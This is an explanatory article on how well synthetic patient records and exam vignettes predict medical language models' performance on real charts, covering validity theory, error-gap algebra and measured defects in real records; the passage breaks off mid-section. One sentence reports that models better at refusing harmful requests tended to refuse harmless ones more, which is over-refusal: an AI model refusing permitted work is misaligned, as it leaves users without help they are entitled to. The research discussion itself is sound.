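# Testing medical AI on synthetic patient records: what the scores show about real charts

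## Patient records, synthetic records and why AI is tested on them

An electronic health record, or chart, contains the notes, test results, medication lists and codes that document one patient's care. Hospitals and software companies want large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read charts and help clinicians act on them, for instance by summarizing a hospital stay or suggesting a diagnosis. These models need testing before clinicians rely on them, but real charts are private and hard to get. Testers therefore often use synthetic records, which describe patients who do not exist, or vignettes, the short written cases used in medical exams. How well scores on this material predict a model's behavior on real charts is an open question.

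A synthetic note might describe a 71-year-old man with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), two days of black stools, a low blood count and one relevant drug, the blood thinner apixaban. Those two lines are enough to raise the worry that he is bleeding while on a blood thinner. In a real chart, the same man might have forty notes from three clinics, with his previous blood count at another hospital. Staff have repeatedly copied forward a medication list from January that still includes warfarin, an older blood thinner. A cardiology note from May records that the cardiologist stopped warfarin and started apixaban, but the list was never corrected. Confusing the two drugs matters because vitamin K counters warfarin but not apixaban.

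### What reading a chart involves

Deciding what to do from the tidy note takes only some medical knowledge. With the chart, the reader first has to find the May note and reconcile it with the list, recognizing that a cardiologist's deliberate change is better evidence than a list nobody has updated since winter. This is clinical reasoning over a chart, and it requires medical knowledge only fairly late in the process.

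Even finding the relevant evidence in a patient's record can be hard. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) describes real clinical work as reasoning over records that span many encounters across months or years, with the evidence scattered over notes, laboratory results and imaging reports in different formats. The notes themselves also vary. *Clinical document corpora* (Hahn, 2025), a survey of German medical text collections, mentions a German classification with more than 400 types of clinical document, and eye departments whose abbreviations make sense only inside their own hospital.

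Sometimes the chart lacks the fact needed to make a decision, and the clinician should order a test or ask the patient. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) contrasts licensing exams, where every question contains enough information to answer it, with clinical practice, where clinicians start with less than they need and have to gather the rest.

### Where test cases come from

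The material in use runs from lightly edited real charts to exam questions, and something drops out at each step away from the ward.

The records closest to care are real charts from which a hospital has removed names and other identifying details. MIMIC, from a hospital in Boston, is one of the most widely used collections. *Med-HEAL* (2026) says that two of its versions, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, contain discharge summaries, radiology reports, laboratory results and treatment histories. Such charts are useful for testing because they keep the stale lists and contradictions of the originals. A test that uses real charts can still set an artificial task. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) points out that DiReCT and MIMIC-CDM, two diagnosis tests that use clinical records, restrict the answer to a fixed set of diseases, which a doctor in an emergency department doesn't have. The paper's own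 test uses 9,302 real emergency encounters for chest pain, adds images of the patients' heart tracings, and leaves the answer open.

A rewritten note is a real note that a language model has rephrased, so its facts come from actual care but its wording does not. Machine translation is similar, and Hahn found three distinct German collections of translated clinical text. Rewriting can keep the real mix of diseases and the odd course that an actual illness takes, but it will probably lose details such as local abbreviations and paragraphs pasted in from earlier notes. Some researchers go further and condense real cases into vignettes. According to *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, this approach is more likely to capture broad clinical variety, but a random sample may miss rare and dangerous conditions and include many near-identical cases of common ones.

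Language models can also write the whole record. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, reviewed 59 biomedical studies that used language models to generate synthetic data, mostly text. In 44 of them, the researchers prompted a model, giving it written instructions about the format, content and style they wanted. Another 12 fine-tuned a model, training it further on example data. The results can be fluent and cheap to produce, and they don't describe real people.

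Rao and colleagues sort 59 datasets by purpose into training, supplementing real data, or protecting privacy, and 40 fall under training. Their scheme has no category for testing. A slightly unrealistic record may do little harm among thousands of training examples, but in a test set it can lower a good model's score or let a bad model pass. Human reviewers checked the output in only 44% of the studies.

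Synthea is older and doesn't use a language model. It simulates patients using programmed rules about how diseases develop and how clinicians respond. According to Park and colleagues, its output follows FHIR, the standard format hospital systems use to exchange data, and consists of structured codes with no narrative. A Synthea patient could therefore have codes for atrial fibrillation and apixaban but no note explaining a change in medication.

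Developers sometimes add the missing activity by hand. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) describes a test set that began as Synthea patients inside a working record system, where staff acting as clinicians placed orders and filled in nursing forms. The records then passed through the same software as those of actual clients, so they reflected how the product works. The paper warns that they may reflect real patients less accurately, because this method can make cases too alike, simplify the pattern of missing data and leave the demographic fields too clean.

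Clinicians write test cases too. LongHealth, for example, consists of 20 fictional patients with multiple-choice questions. Cases by experts tend to be medically sound, but *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* observes that there are usually too few of them to cover the range of people who seek care. Published case reports only partly fit in this group. Their patients are real, but the author writes the report after learning the diagnosis, and journals pick cases for their teaching value. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* criticizes several current diagnosis tests for this bias. A report about the man with black stools would probably leave out the outdated medication list unless the case was meant to teach readers about it.

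Exam vignettes are the furthest from real care. The standard set, MedQA, holds 61,097 questions from the medical licensing exams of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025, *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*). Testers mostly use a much smaller English portion, which *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* describes as 1,273 cases, each with a clinical scenario, a question and four possible answers, one of them correct. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, compared MedQA with notes from a large academic medical center. They found that MedQA puts more weight on diagnosis and less on treatment than the notes do, and that its vignettes deliberately include only the information needed to answer the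 question. This suits an exam for students, but it removes almost all the work of finding and reconciling information, and the four options remove some of the deciding.

### Why testers use invented patients

Privacy is the reason people give most readily, and the obstacles are real. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a hospital that takes the standard route to sharing records must first remove or replace 18 kinds of identifying detail, and it usually has the recipient sign a data use agreement. The European Union's data protection law has no such checklist and, on Hahn's reading, requires patients' explicit consent for outside use. German hospitals have mostly responded by keeping their records in-house. Hahn counted 32 distinct collections of real German clinical text, nearly all closed to outsiders. Synthetic collections are much easier to publish, but he found only three. Most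 of the substitutes in his survey are nonclinical texts such as journal articles, drug labels and social media posts.

Anyone can download a synthetic record, rerun the test and check the result. This is valuable because results in this field are seldom checked that way. *InclusionMed* (2026), an effort to audit medical AI tests, collected 388 candidate tests and found enough material to reproduce only 104 of them directly. It found no public material for 93.

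However, public test cases can end up in the text that developers use to train models, and a model may then score well because it was trained on the answers. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, assessed 56 medical tests and judged that 49 had no safeguards against this. Synthetic records are also not the only way to protect patients' privacy. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals compare results on public tests with results on their own charts and publish only how well the two agree, so that no record leaves the hospital.

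The stronger reason for testing on synthetic records is ground truth, the answer against which a tester marks the model's output. A chart holds what clinicians wrote down, which is not the same as what was wrong with the patient. Suppose the man with black stools also takes ibuprofen for his knee, but nobody asked, so his chart doesn't mention it. Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, yet if a model suggests a painkiller as a contributing cause, a tester marking against the chart will count this as a mistake or a fabrication. Park and colleagues point out that with missing notes, documentation errors and inconsistent coding, a tester cannot tell whether the model reasoned badly or the record was incomplete. They fix the diagnoses for their own synthetic patients before a language model writes any of the story, so the answer key does not depend on what somebody documented.

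In an answer key of this kind, the author decides which answers are correct, but the key can still be poor. The text may lack the evidence that the answer requires, or it may support a second answer equally well, and only a careful reader will notice. Chen and colleagues found no clear audit or expert review of the data in 31 of their 56 tests. *InclusionMed* excludes entirely AI-generated tests under its trustworthiness criteria.

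Synthetic records also give testers more control. A tester can add the January medication list to an invented patient's chart, run the case, then remove the list and run it again. Any consistent difference in the answers comes from the list. In a real chart, the effect of a contradiction is hard to separate from the effects of the patient, the hospital and everything else on the page, because there is no otherwise identical chart without it. Testers can also write up rare emergencies that a random sample of real visits would miss. But they can't deliberately include defects that nobody has thought of. A tester who has never seen an outdated medication list will not add one, and a simulator will leave gaps in the data only where its programmers put them.

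### How common each source is

Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years. Sixty percent used public tests based on medical exams, most often MedQA, and 40% used real hospital data. Bedi and colleagues examined a broader set of 519 studies of language models on health care tasks and found that only 5% used data from real patient care, according to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. The different samples probably explain much of the gap, since highly cited papers are more likely to come from groups backed by a hospital.

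Most newer counts cover a single specialty. In eye medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, from October 2025, found real patient data in 45 of 187 studies, or 24%. Half used virtual patients or questions with no patient in them, and the remaining quarter did not describe their methods well enough for the reviewers to tell. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, from February 2026, found real patient data in 32% of 31 studies, and the rest used synthetic vignettes or curated cases. In the small field of sports injury, *Applications of natural language processing and large language models in sports injury* counted six studies on real-world text, a category that included news and social media posts, and 17 on simulated questions and cases.

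These shares are all well above 5%, but the specialties and definitions differ too much to show a trend. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a wider review from August 2026, covers 157 health care studies of models that look up documents before they answer. Of these studies, 37 used simulated vignettes or cases, 21 had the model search health records, and only three reported on a system in actual use.

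The pattern is similar when we count the tests themselves instead of the studies that use them. Gong and colleagues classify 21 of 39 medical tests as knowledge-based, 15 as practice-based and three as mixed. The practice-based group includes a set of Swedish licensing exam questions, so the label does not necessarily mean that a test draws on real patients. The review's table lists medical reports, health records or hospital systems as the source of questions for only four of the 39 tests. Chen and colleagues attribute the preference for exam material to convenience.

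All of these test counts are going out of date quickly. Of the 388 tests that *InclusionMed* gathered, 370 came out in 2025 or 2026, many of them too late for either review to include. *InclusionMed* sorts the tests by the user's role and the skill involved, not by where the cases came from, so the current share of tests based on real charts is unknown.

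## What a test score has to show before it supports a claim of safety

Suppose a model makes harmful errors on only 1% of a set of synthetic charts, and its developer concludes that it is safe to advise on real charts. That is a very large inference from the measured 1%, and it can be wrong even if the marking was flawless. Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that researchers never validate a test itself, "only a principle for making inferences" from it. The same score may support one inference but not another, so whether a synthetic test is valid depends on what somebody wants to conclude from it.

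### Criterion, content and construct validity

Criterion validity is how well a test score predicts performance on the real task. To check it, the tester gives the test, measures the outcome that matters separately, and computes the correlation between the two. The test doesn't have to resemble the job. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may care a lot about something the block score predicts. For the safety claim, the outcome that matters is how often a model makes harmful errors on real charts. A tester would therefore run several models on both synthetic and real charts and compare the results, as Alaa and colleagues did with MedQA questions and matched hospital notes.

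The real-world measure can also be faulty. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter, and they doubt that this rating is better evidence than the test it is supposed to check. Charts can be unreliable too, as with the unrecorded ibuprofen. When a model does well on synthetic charts and badly on real ones, errors in the answer key for the real charts are one possible cause.

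Content validity is how well the test items cover the range of the real task. To achieve it, the tester defines the whole set of relevant situations and samples from it systematically. For medical AI, that set is made up of the charts a hospital actually holds and the requests its clinicians would make. The tester must find out how many of those charts contain an outdated medication list or lack a key result, then choose or write test cases in similar proportions. Testers often skip this step. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever cases are easy to get.

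Matching the overall statistics of real records isn't enough either, because a good match overall can hide poor matches in every subgroup. In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) used four methods to generate synthetic versions of a 50,000-person data set on heart disease risk. All four reproduced the overall distributions. They then trained risk predictors on the synthetic data and measured how far the calibration slope, which compares predicted with observed risk, was from its ideal value. For the best method, the overall deviation was 0.048, slightly better than the 0.065 for the original data. Within five bands of social disadvantage, that method's deviation rose to between 0.15 and 0.35, against 0.04 to 0.08 for the original. The original data set was itself simulated and contained no clinical notes, so these figures don't carry over to charts.

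A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl say researchers need construct validity whenever no single outcome or list of tasks fully defines the quality they have in mind, as is the case with safety. The tester has to ask what explains the differences in scores. A model might do well on charts with conflicting medication lists because it weighs the evidence for each drug, or because whoever wrote the charts always put the correct drug in the last note.

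*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as a set of clean charts leaves out reconciling contradictions. Irrelevant features can also affect the scores. An accidental clue like the one in the last note makes the test too easy, while a file format that no hospital uses could make it too hard and fail a good model.

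Cronbach and Meehl point out that if coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of the underlying ability. Developers routinely give models further training, which allows the same check. If training on synthetic charts improves a model's synthetic score but doesn't reduce its harmful errors on real charts, the model has probably learned something specific to synthetic charts.

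Safety seems to be especially hard to measure as a single quality. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 general AI benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for reasoning or knowledge mostly did. Correlations between benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, were often weak and sometimes negative. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

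Desai and colleagues think safety may consist of several different things, so they don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly made. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests, for example, tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. Medicine has a similar tension, since a model that sends everyone to the emergency department will never miss a bleed but wouldn't be a safe adviser for a whole city. Testers therefore have to say which errors count against safety. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports from the same review of 445 papers that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of their subject or none at all.

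Messick saw the three kinds of validity as evidence about what a score means, and he objected to picking whichever kind is easiest to show. He thought each kind affects how convincing the others are. A correlation with real-chart performance is more convincing if the tester can also explain it, and a carefully sampled set of cases is weaker evidence if the formatting gives away the answers. He accepted that some evidence may be impossible to get, in which case the tester has to make a stronger argument from the rest.

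Messick also wanted testers to consider the consequences of using a score, though some measurement specialists thought this put too much into the idea of validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review in a different field, leaves out consequences. It also leaves out criterion validity, on the grounds that no established standard exists for the behaviors it examines. Medical testers are better placed to assess criterion validity because hospitals can run models on real charts.

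### Level, ranking and kind of failure

Even when a tester has results from both synthetic and real charts, "the test predicted real performance" can mean several things. The test may have predicted how often a model makes harmful errors (the level of performance), which of several models makes the fewest (the ranking), or what goes wrong (the kind of failure), such as relying on an outdated list or inventing an allergy.

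A test can get one of these right and the others wrong. Suppose every model makes three times as many harmful errors on real charts as on synthetic ones. The correlation would be perfect and the ranking correct, so a hospital could use the synthetic test to choose between models. But the test would underestimate every model's harmful errors by a factor of three, and the hospital might buy the best model when none was good enough. A high correlation, the usual evidence for criterion validity, can't rule this out.

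The kind of failure matters because it determines what anyone can do about it. Two models may each make harmful errors on 2% of charts, one by inventing allergies and the other by recommending a drug that a specialist has stopped. A pharmacist may well catch the stopped drug, but an invented allergy could deprive a patient of the right antibiotic without anybody noticing. This difference doesn't show in a total score. Messick made a related complaint about school tests, where good results in some algebra skills can offset poor results in others that the next course requires.

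To claim that a model is safe, a developer needs to know how well it performs on real charts, not just how it ranks against other models, and to understand its kinds of failure well enough to judge their harm.

### The gap formula

Some simple algebra shows how the level can go wrong. Sort all charts into types, such as clean, contradictory and incomplete, and call each type s. Let p be the share of charts that belong to a type and e the model's rate of harmful errors on that type. Each of these has a real value and a synthetic one. The overall error rate is the average over types, weighted by how common they are:

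real error = Σ p_real e_real

synthetic error = Σ p_syn e_syn

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the types". Now imagine a third test that contains synthetic cases but mixes them in the real proportions. Its error rate is Σ p_real e_syn. Subtracting this quantity and adding it back again changes nothing, but it lets us split the difference in two:

real error − synthetic error = Σ (p_real − p_syn) e_syn + Σ p_real (e_real − e_syn)

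The first sum is the effect of a different mix of cases, and it is positive when real charts include more of the types that are hard for the model. The second sum is the effect of real cases being harder than synthetic cases with the same label. For example, a synthetic chart and a real one may both be labeled contradictory, but the two medication lists are on the same page in the synthetic chart and thirty notes apart in the real one.

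The method is much older than language models. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* traces it to Kitagawa's work on the difference between two rates. For example, the death rates of two populations may differ partly because one population is older. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* uses the method to separate differences in patients' ages from differences in survival at the same age.

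*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) develops a version for machine learning. In one example, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The paper divides such a drop into the parts caused by an increase in hard cases that were already common, a changed relationship between facts and outcomes in comparable cases, and poor results on cases that were rare or missing before. It separates the last part because error rates can only be compared for cases that occur in both sets of data.

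The same restriction applies to medical tests. If a synthetic test contains no contradictory charts, p_syn is zero for that type, so the type contributes nothing to the synthetic error. A model that would handle every contradictory chart correctly gets the same score as one that would get every one wrong, provided they do equally well on the other charts. For contradictory charts, e_syn is undefined, and no statistical adjustment of the other results can supply a value. Other evidence, such as a different test or experience with similar models, might help estimate the error rate.

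### An invented example

The numbers below are invented to show the size of the effect. A model makes harmful errors on 1% of clean charts and 12% of contradictory ones. A hospital where 20% of real charts are contradictory uses the model 50,000 times.

| Type of chart | Uses | Harmful error rate | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40,000 | 1% | 400 |
| Contradictory | 10,000 | 12% | 1,200 |
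| All | 50,000 | 3.2% | 1,600 |

A test on only clean charts gives an error rate of 1%, so the hospital expects 500 harmful errors. It gets 1,600, three quarters of them on contradictory charts, which the test didn't include. The 1% was correct for clean charts. But even if the hospital knew that 20% of its charts were contradictory, it could only have concluded from this result that the true rate was between 0.8%, if the model never failed on a contradictory chart, and 20.8%, if it always did.

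The clean test can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model makes harmful errors on 2% of clean charts and 3% of contradictory ones. Its harmful error rate on the clean test is twice the first model's, but its real rate is 2.2%, below the first model's 3.2%.

Now suppose the testers notice the problem and make 20% of their synthetic charts contradictory, but write contradictions that are too easy to spot. The first model gets only 4% of these charts wrong. The predicted error rate is then 1.6%, half the true rate. Since the share of contradictory charts is now correct, the whole remaining gap comes from contradictions in real charts being harder to spot.

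In practice, both the mix of cases and their difficulty will be wrong at once, which makes it hard to say which matters more. If only 5% of the synthetic charts are contradictory and the contradictions are still too easy, the test predicts 1.15%, leaving a gap of 2.05 percentage points. By the formula above, the mix of cases accounts for 0.45 points and the harder cases for 1.6. An equally valid calculation starts from a test with real charts in the synthetic proportions. It divides the same gap into 1.65 points for the mix and 0.4 for the harder cases, so the mix appears to matter more.

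*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can also happen with real data, in a closely related method that researchers might use to compare death rates at two hospitals. The cancer survival study averages the two populations' values, which here would give 1.05 points for the mix and 1.0 for the harder cases. A tester who reports only one version could persuade a developer to fix the wrong thing.

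The formula also covers only the model's answer. A clinician may catch an error or ignore good advice, and e doesn't measure either. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* tries to measure this part by reanalyzing a trial in which accuracy fell from 95%, when the models worked alone on complete cases, to 34%, when members of the public used them. The paper attributes 31 of the 61 points to differences that a better test could reproduce, such as patients writing their own questions over several messages. It attributes the other 30 to what happened between the model's answer and the person's decision, which a test of the model alone can't measure. These numbers come from a single trial, and the paper warns that they may not hold elsewhere.

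### How many difficult charts a test needs

Including a few contradictory charts in a test may not help much. If the model makes a harmful error on 12% of them, it has an 88% chance of getting through any one safely. A test with five contradictory charts then has a 53% chance (0.88^5) of showing no failure, even though the model would make 1,200 harmful errors on such charts in the hospital. Testers need 24 contradictory charts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they draw real charts at random and 20% are contradictory, they have to read about 120 to find that many.

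One failure isn't enough to show how common the problem is. One failure in 24 suggests a rate of about 4%, a third of the true rate. A perfect result is even easier to misread. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that passes all 24 could still have a real failure rate of almost 12%, and one that passes all five could have a rate of 45%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 contradictory charts with no failures.

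These figures apply only if the charts are independent. Twenty-four charts made from one template, with different names and doses, may be closer to one test case than to 24.

A large test can hide poor performance on a rare type of chart just as a small one can. Five contradictory charts among 1,000 would raise the expected overall error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so researchers have to report the error rate for each type separately, with the number of cases. Such reporting is uncommon in AI research generally. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that in the review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

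### What a synthetic test can support

Every test simplifies, including the good ones, so simplification alone doesn't rule out synthetic charts. Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer as an example. People first trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with what felt hot, and now they trust it over their own skin. Synthetic charts could conceivably come to be trusted over real ones in the same way, since their author knows the right answer and a real chart may have it wrong. But they would first need a history like the thermometer's, which gave consistent results, agreed with other physical measurements, and was eventually explained by a theory in physics.

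Medical exams, which also simplify practice and partly determine who may practice medicine, are a weaker precedent for relying on simplified tests of AI than they seem. Alaa and colleagues argue that examiners refined these exams over decades by observing people, and that there is no compelling reason to assume they work the same way for language models. A student who passes has usually also spent years around patients and their charts, and that training covers some of what the exam leaves out.

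The better reply is that a synthetic test can be perfectly valid for a narrower claim than "safe on real charts". It can support several:

- The model is capable of a particular mistake. One fair case with a sound answer key is enough to show this, though not how often it will happen.
- The model has a particular piece of knowledge or skill when the chart is clear, such as knowing that vitamin K doesn't counter apixaban.
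- A specific change to these records, such as adding an outdated medication list, causes the model to answer differently.
- A new version of the model does worse than the old one on a fixed set of cases, which is useful to know before releasing an update.
- The model has a certain error rate on stated types of synthetic chart in stated proportions. This becomes an estimate for a hospital only once somebody has measured the proportions there and checked the error rate for each type against real charts.

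Synthetic tests are much better at finding problems than at showing that there are none. A harmful error on a realistic synthetic chart gives a developer good reason to delay a release. A test that finds no errors provides evidence only about the types of chart it included, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of cases.

Some researchers already limit their claims in this way. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) states that it intends to measure evidence-based clinical reasoning, and tests this ability separately through guideline knowledge, standardized cases and scenarios built from laboratory records. It doesn't treat a good score as a sign that a model is ready for use.

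Cronbach and Meehl expected a test's developer to state how the scores should be interpreted, how well supported that interpretation is, and the evidence and reasoning behind it. They held that anyone deciding whether to use a test should treat it as unproven until the evidence supports it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* proposes a modern version of this, a "BenchmarkCard" on which the test's designers record facts such as who wrote the cases and whether each one contains all the information needed. A hospital would then mark which of these conditions hold on its own wards. The cards are only a proposal so far, and nobody knows whether they would change what hospitals decide.

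## How synthetic records differ from real charts

To apply the gap formula to a hospital, a tester needs to know how common each defect is in that hospital's charts. Researchers have measured several defects, usually one at a time and in a single hospital system, and found that most are common. Far fewer have compared synthetic text with real text. Those who did mostly checked whether the synthetic text reads well or keeps its information, but a synthetic record can do both and still be much easier for a model than a real chart.

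### Copied text

The best-measured difference is duplicated text. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analyzed all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital group, wrote about nearly two million adult patients from 2015 through 2020. Their program counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicated. In four common types of note, the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, and in the records with the most notes it approached 60%. The true figures are probably higher, because the program missed anything a clinician had paraphrased.

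Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, found similar levels of repeated text at a teaching hospital in Oregon, although they compared each note only with the same author's previous note on that patient. The median share of identical text rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018, while the median note grew from 401 words to 642. For the last two years, they also had software logs that recorded how text was entered. In 2018, clinicians typed only 29.4% of the average note and copied 14.7%, while templates supplied 55.9%. A template can insert normal examination findings by default, so a chart may record that a patient's lungs were clear when nobody listened to them.

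Steinkamp and colleagues think copying is a reasonable response to software that requires a new document for every visit and every author, since pasting old facts into the latest note keeps them visible. Billing requirements also add text. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, an observational study of surgical teams, a senior surgeon defined a good note as one that "meets billing requirements; no more, no less". Someone writing a synthetic record has no earlier note to copy and no bill to justify.

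Copying text between notes can make an outdated fact appear more often in a chart than the current one. Suppose staff pasted the January medication list into 25 of the 40 notes about the man with black stools. Warfarin then appears 25 times and the switch to apixaban once, so a model that picks the most frequently mentioned drug will wrongly conclude that he still takes warfarin. Relying on the newest note alone isn't safe either. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), people who extract data from charts said that the latest note often holds everything they need, but that they still need the earlier notes when the latest one contains text copied forward in error.

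In real charts, new information is also spread across many notes. Telephone notes at Penn Medicine averaged 42 new words each, so a reader would have to open about twelve of them to find 500 new words.

These figures may already be out of date for some departments. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied-forward text in emergency notes that clinicians wrote with AI assistance. The researchers did not check the notes for accuracy, and they cite other work showing that such software makes documentation errors. A test set modeled on charts from 2020 could therefore contain too much copied text and none of the errors that AI software introduces.

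### Errors and missing entries

A computer can find duplicated text, but finding an error takes somebody who knows what happened, as patients often do. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three American health systems who could read their visit notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, not counting spelling. Of those, 42.3% called the mistake somewhat or very serious, which is about 9% of all the readers.

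Of the very serious mistakes, the researchers could classify 356, including 98 that concerned a diagnosis, 85 the medical history, and 50 medications or allergies. One patient's pathology summary listed two lymph nodes with cancer where the full report listed three, and the physician had read only the summary. Another patient found a dose wrong by a factor of ten. Twenty-three people found notes or data about somebody else, and others read about examinations that never took place. These descriptions are useful to anyone writing synthetic charts, because few writers would think to include another patient's history.

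The survey measures what patients believed, and nobody checked their reports against other evidence. Only 21.7% of the people invited responded. The figure also can't be converted into errors per note, because patients who had read four or more notes were about three times as likely to report a serious mistake as those who had read one. The result was similar in a smaller survey, *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, where 79 of 445 patients (17.8%) had noticed errors. In *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, 590 of the 1,655 comments that patients had attached to their records concerned errors, omissions or disagreements. That 36% is a share of comments, and people with something to correct are presumably more likely to comment.

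Missing entries are harder to count because somebody has to know what should have been there. *Lost in transcription* examined how accurately staff documented surgical ward rounds. Nearly a third of the "major" discussion, meaning points whose omission would directly or seriously affect care, was missing from the patients' notes. The notes for 11% of the patients contained at least one plan that was wrong. Like the unrecorded ibuprofen, such omissions make the answer key unreliable when a tester uses real charts.

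### Outdated and incomplete medication lists

Medication lists have attracted more research, because a pharmacist can ask patients what they actually take. *Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting*, a Dutch study, compared the hospital's list with actual use for 64 patients. At least one mismatch turned up for 37 of them (58%). Most of the 96 mismatches were drugs missing from the hospital's list, often drugs that a family doctor had prescribed.

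The opposite error, the one in the January list, is listing a drug that the patient no longer needs. It affected 14 of the 64 patients, or 22%. That is close to the 20% of contradictory charts in the previous section's invented example, but with so few patients the true figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. Transplant patients also probably take more drugs and have more prescribers than most people.

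Mismatches in medication records start early in a hospital stay. In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, pharmacists recorded 334 medications for 65 newly admitted patients, while physicians recorded 189 for the same patients. *REAMINAS*, a study of emergency admissions, found that many discrepancies from admission remained in the discharge letter, including some involving high-risk drugs. A family doctor who receives the letter may then copy the error into the patient's long-term plan.

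*Discrepancies in prescribed medications* combines its own results with Norwegian and Swedish studies. It concludes that, outside hospitals, patients and professionals disagree about at least one drug for 70 to 80% of patients, and about 20 to 40% of individual drugs. Its own count treats a difference in dose or frequency as a mismatch even when the drug name agrees. Patients forget things too, so a mismatch doesn't show which source is right.

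### Notes that contradict the tables

A chart records many facts twice, once in a clinician's notes and once in tables of laboratory results, prescriptions and vital signs. For *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), trained annotators checked 105 notes from MIMIC-III against the matching tables, item by item. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also compared notes with tables, but focused on statements that require interpretation, such as a description of the patient's condition when the tables contain only raw measurements.

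| Type of note | Items in conflict, *EHRCon* | Items in conflict, *Towards Error-Free EHRs* |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 727 of 1,908 (38%) | 1,456 of 3,497 (42%) |
| Physician notes | 300 of 1,530 (20%) | 453 of 2,841 (16%) |
| Nursing notes | 141 of 663 (21%) | 286 of 1,704 (17%) |
| All | 1,168 of 4,101 (28%) | 2,195 of 8,042 (27%) |

Many of these conflicts are trivial. In the 2024 data, 56% concerned time, and 58% of those were differences of exactly one hour, which the team suspects the software caused. Leaving out the one-hour differences would lower the overall rate from 28% to roughly 19%. Other conflicts could do harm. More than a third of all conflicts involved the laboratory results table, and 18% involved the medication tables.

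Discharge summaries are the least consistent with the tables in both years. Clinicians write them at the end of a stay, from memory and other notes, while nurses and physicians write daily notes as events happen. Even so, the annotators did not assume that either the note or the table was correct, and marked each item only as consistent or inconsistent.

All the notes come from intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The newer MIMIC-IV would not have allowed the same check because it contains no physician or nursing notes. To protect patients, its makers also deleted the dates from the notes it does contain, so those notes can't be used to test how a model handles conflicting dates. Real charts therefore also lose some of their defects when a hospital prepares them for research.

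Contradictions also occur within a single document. One participant in *"I Know Where to Look"* described getting two conflicting findings from the same note, and some researchers considered some sections of pathology reports less reliable than others.

Abbreviations are the least well measured of these problems. *EHRCon* had to build a search tool because clinicians write "Temp", "White Count" or "Tylenol" where the database has "Temperature", "White Blood Cells" or "Acetaminophen", but it did not count how often this happened.

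### Notes written from a prompt

Language models produce quite different records when they write them from scratch. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, write British mental health records for 12,960 invented patients. Each model wrote an initial assessment, general practice correspondence, a referral and a care plan for every patient. A professor of mental health nursing on the team then examined a sample of 192 texts.

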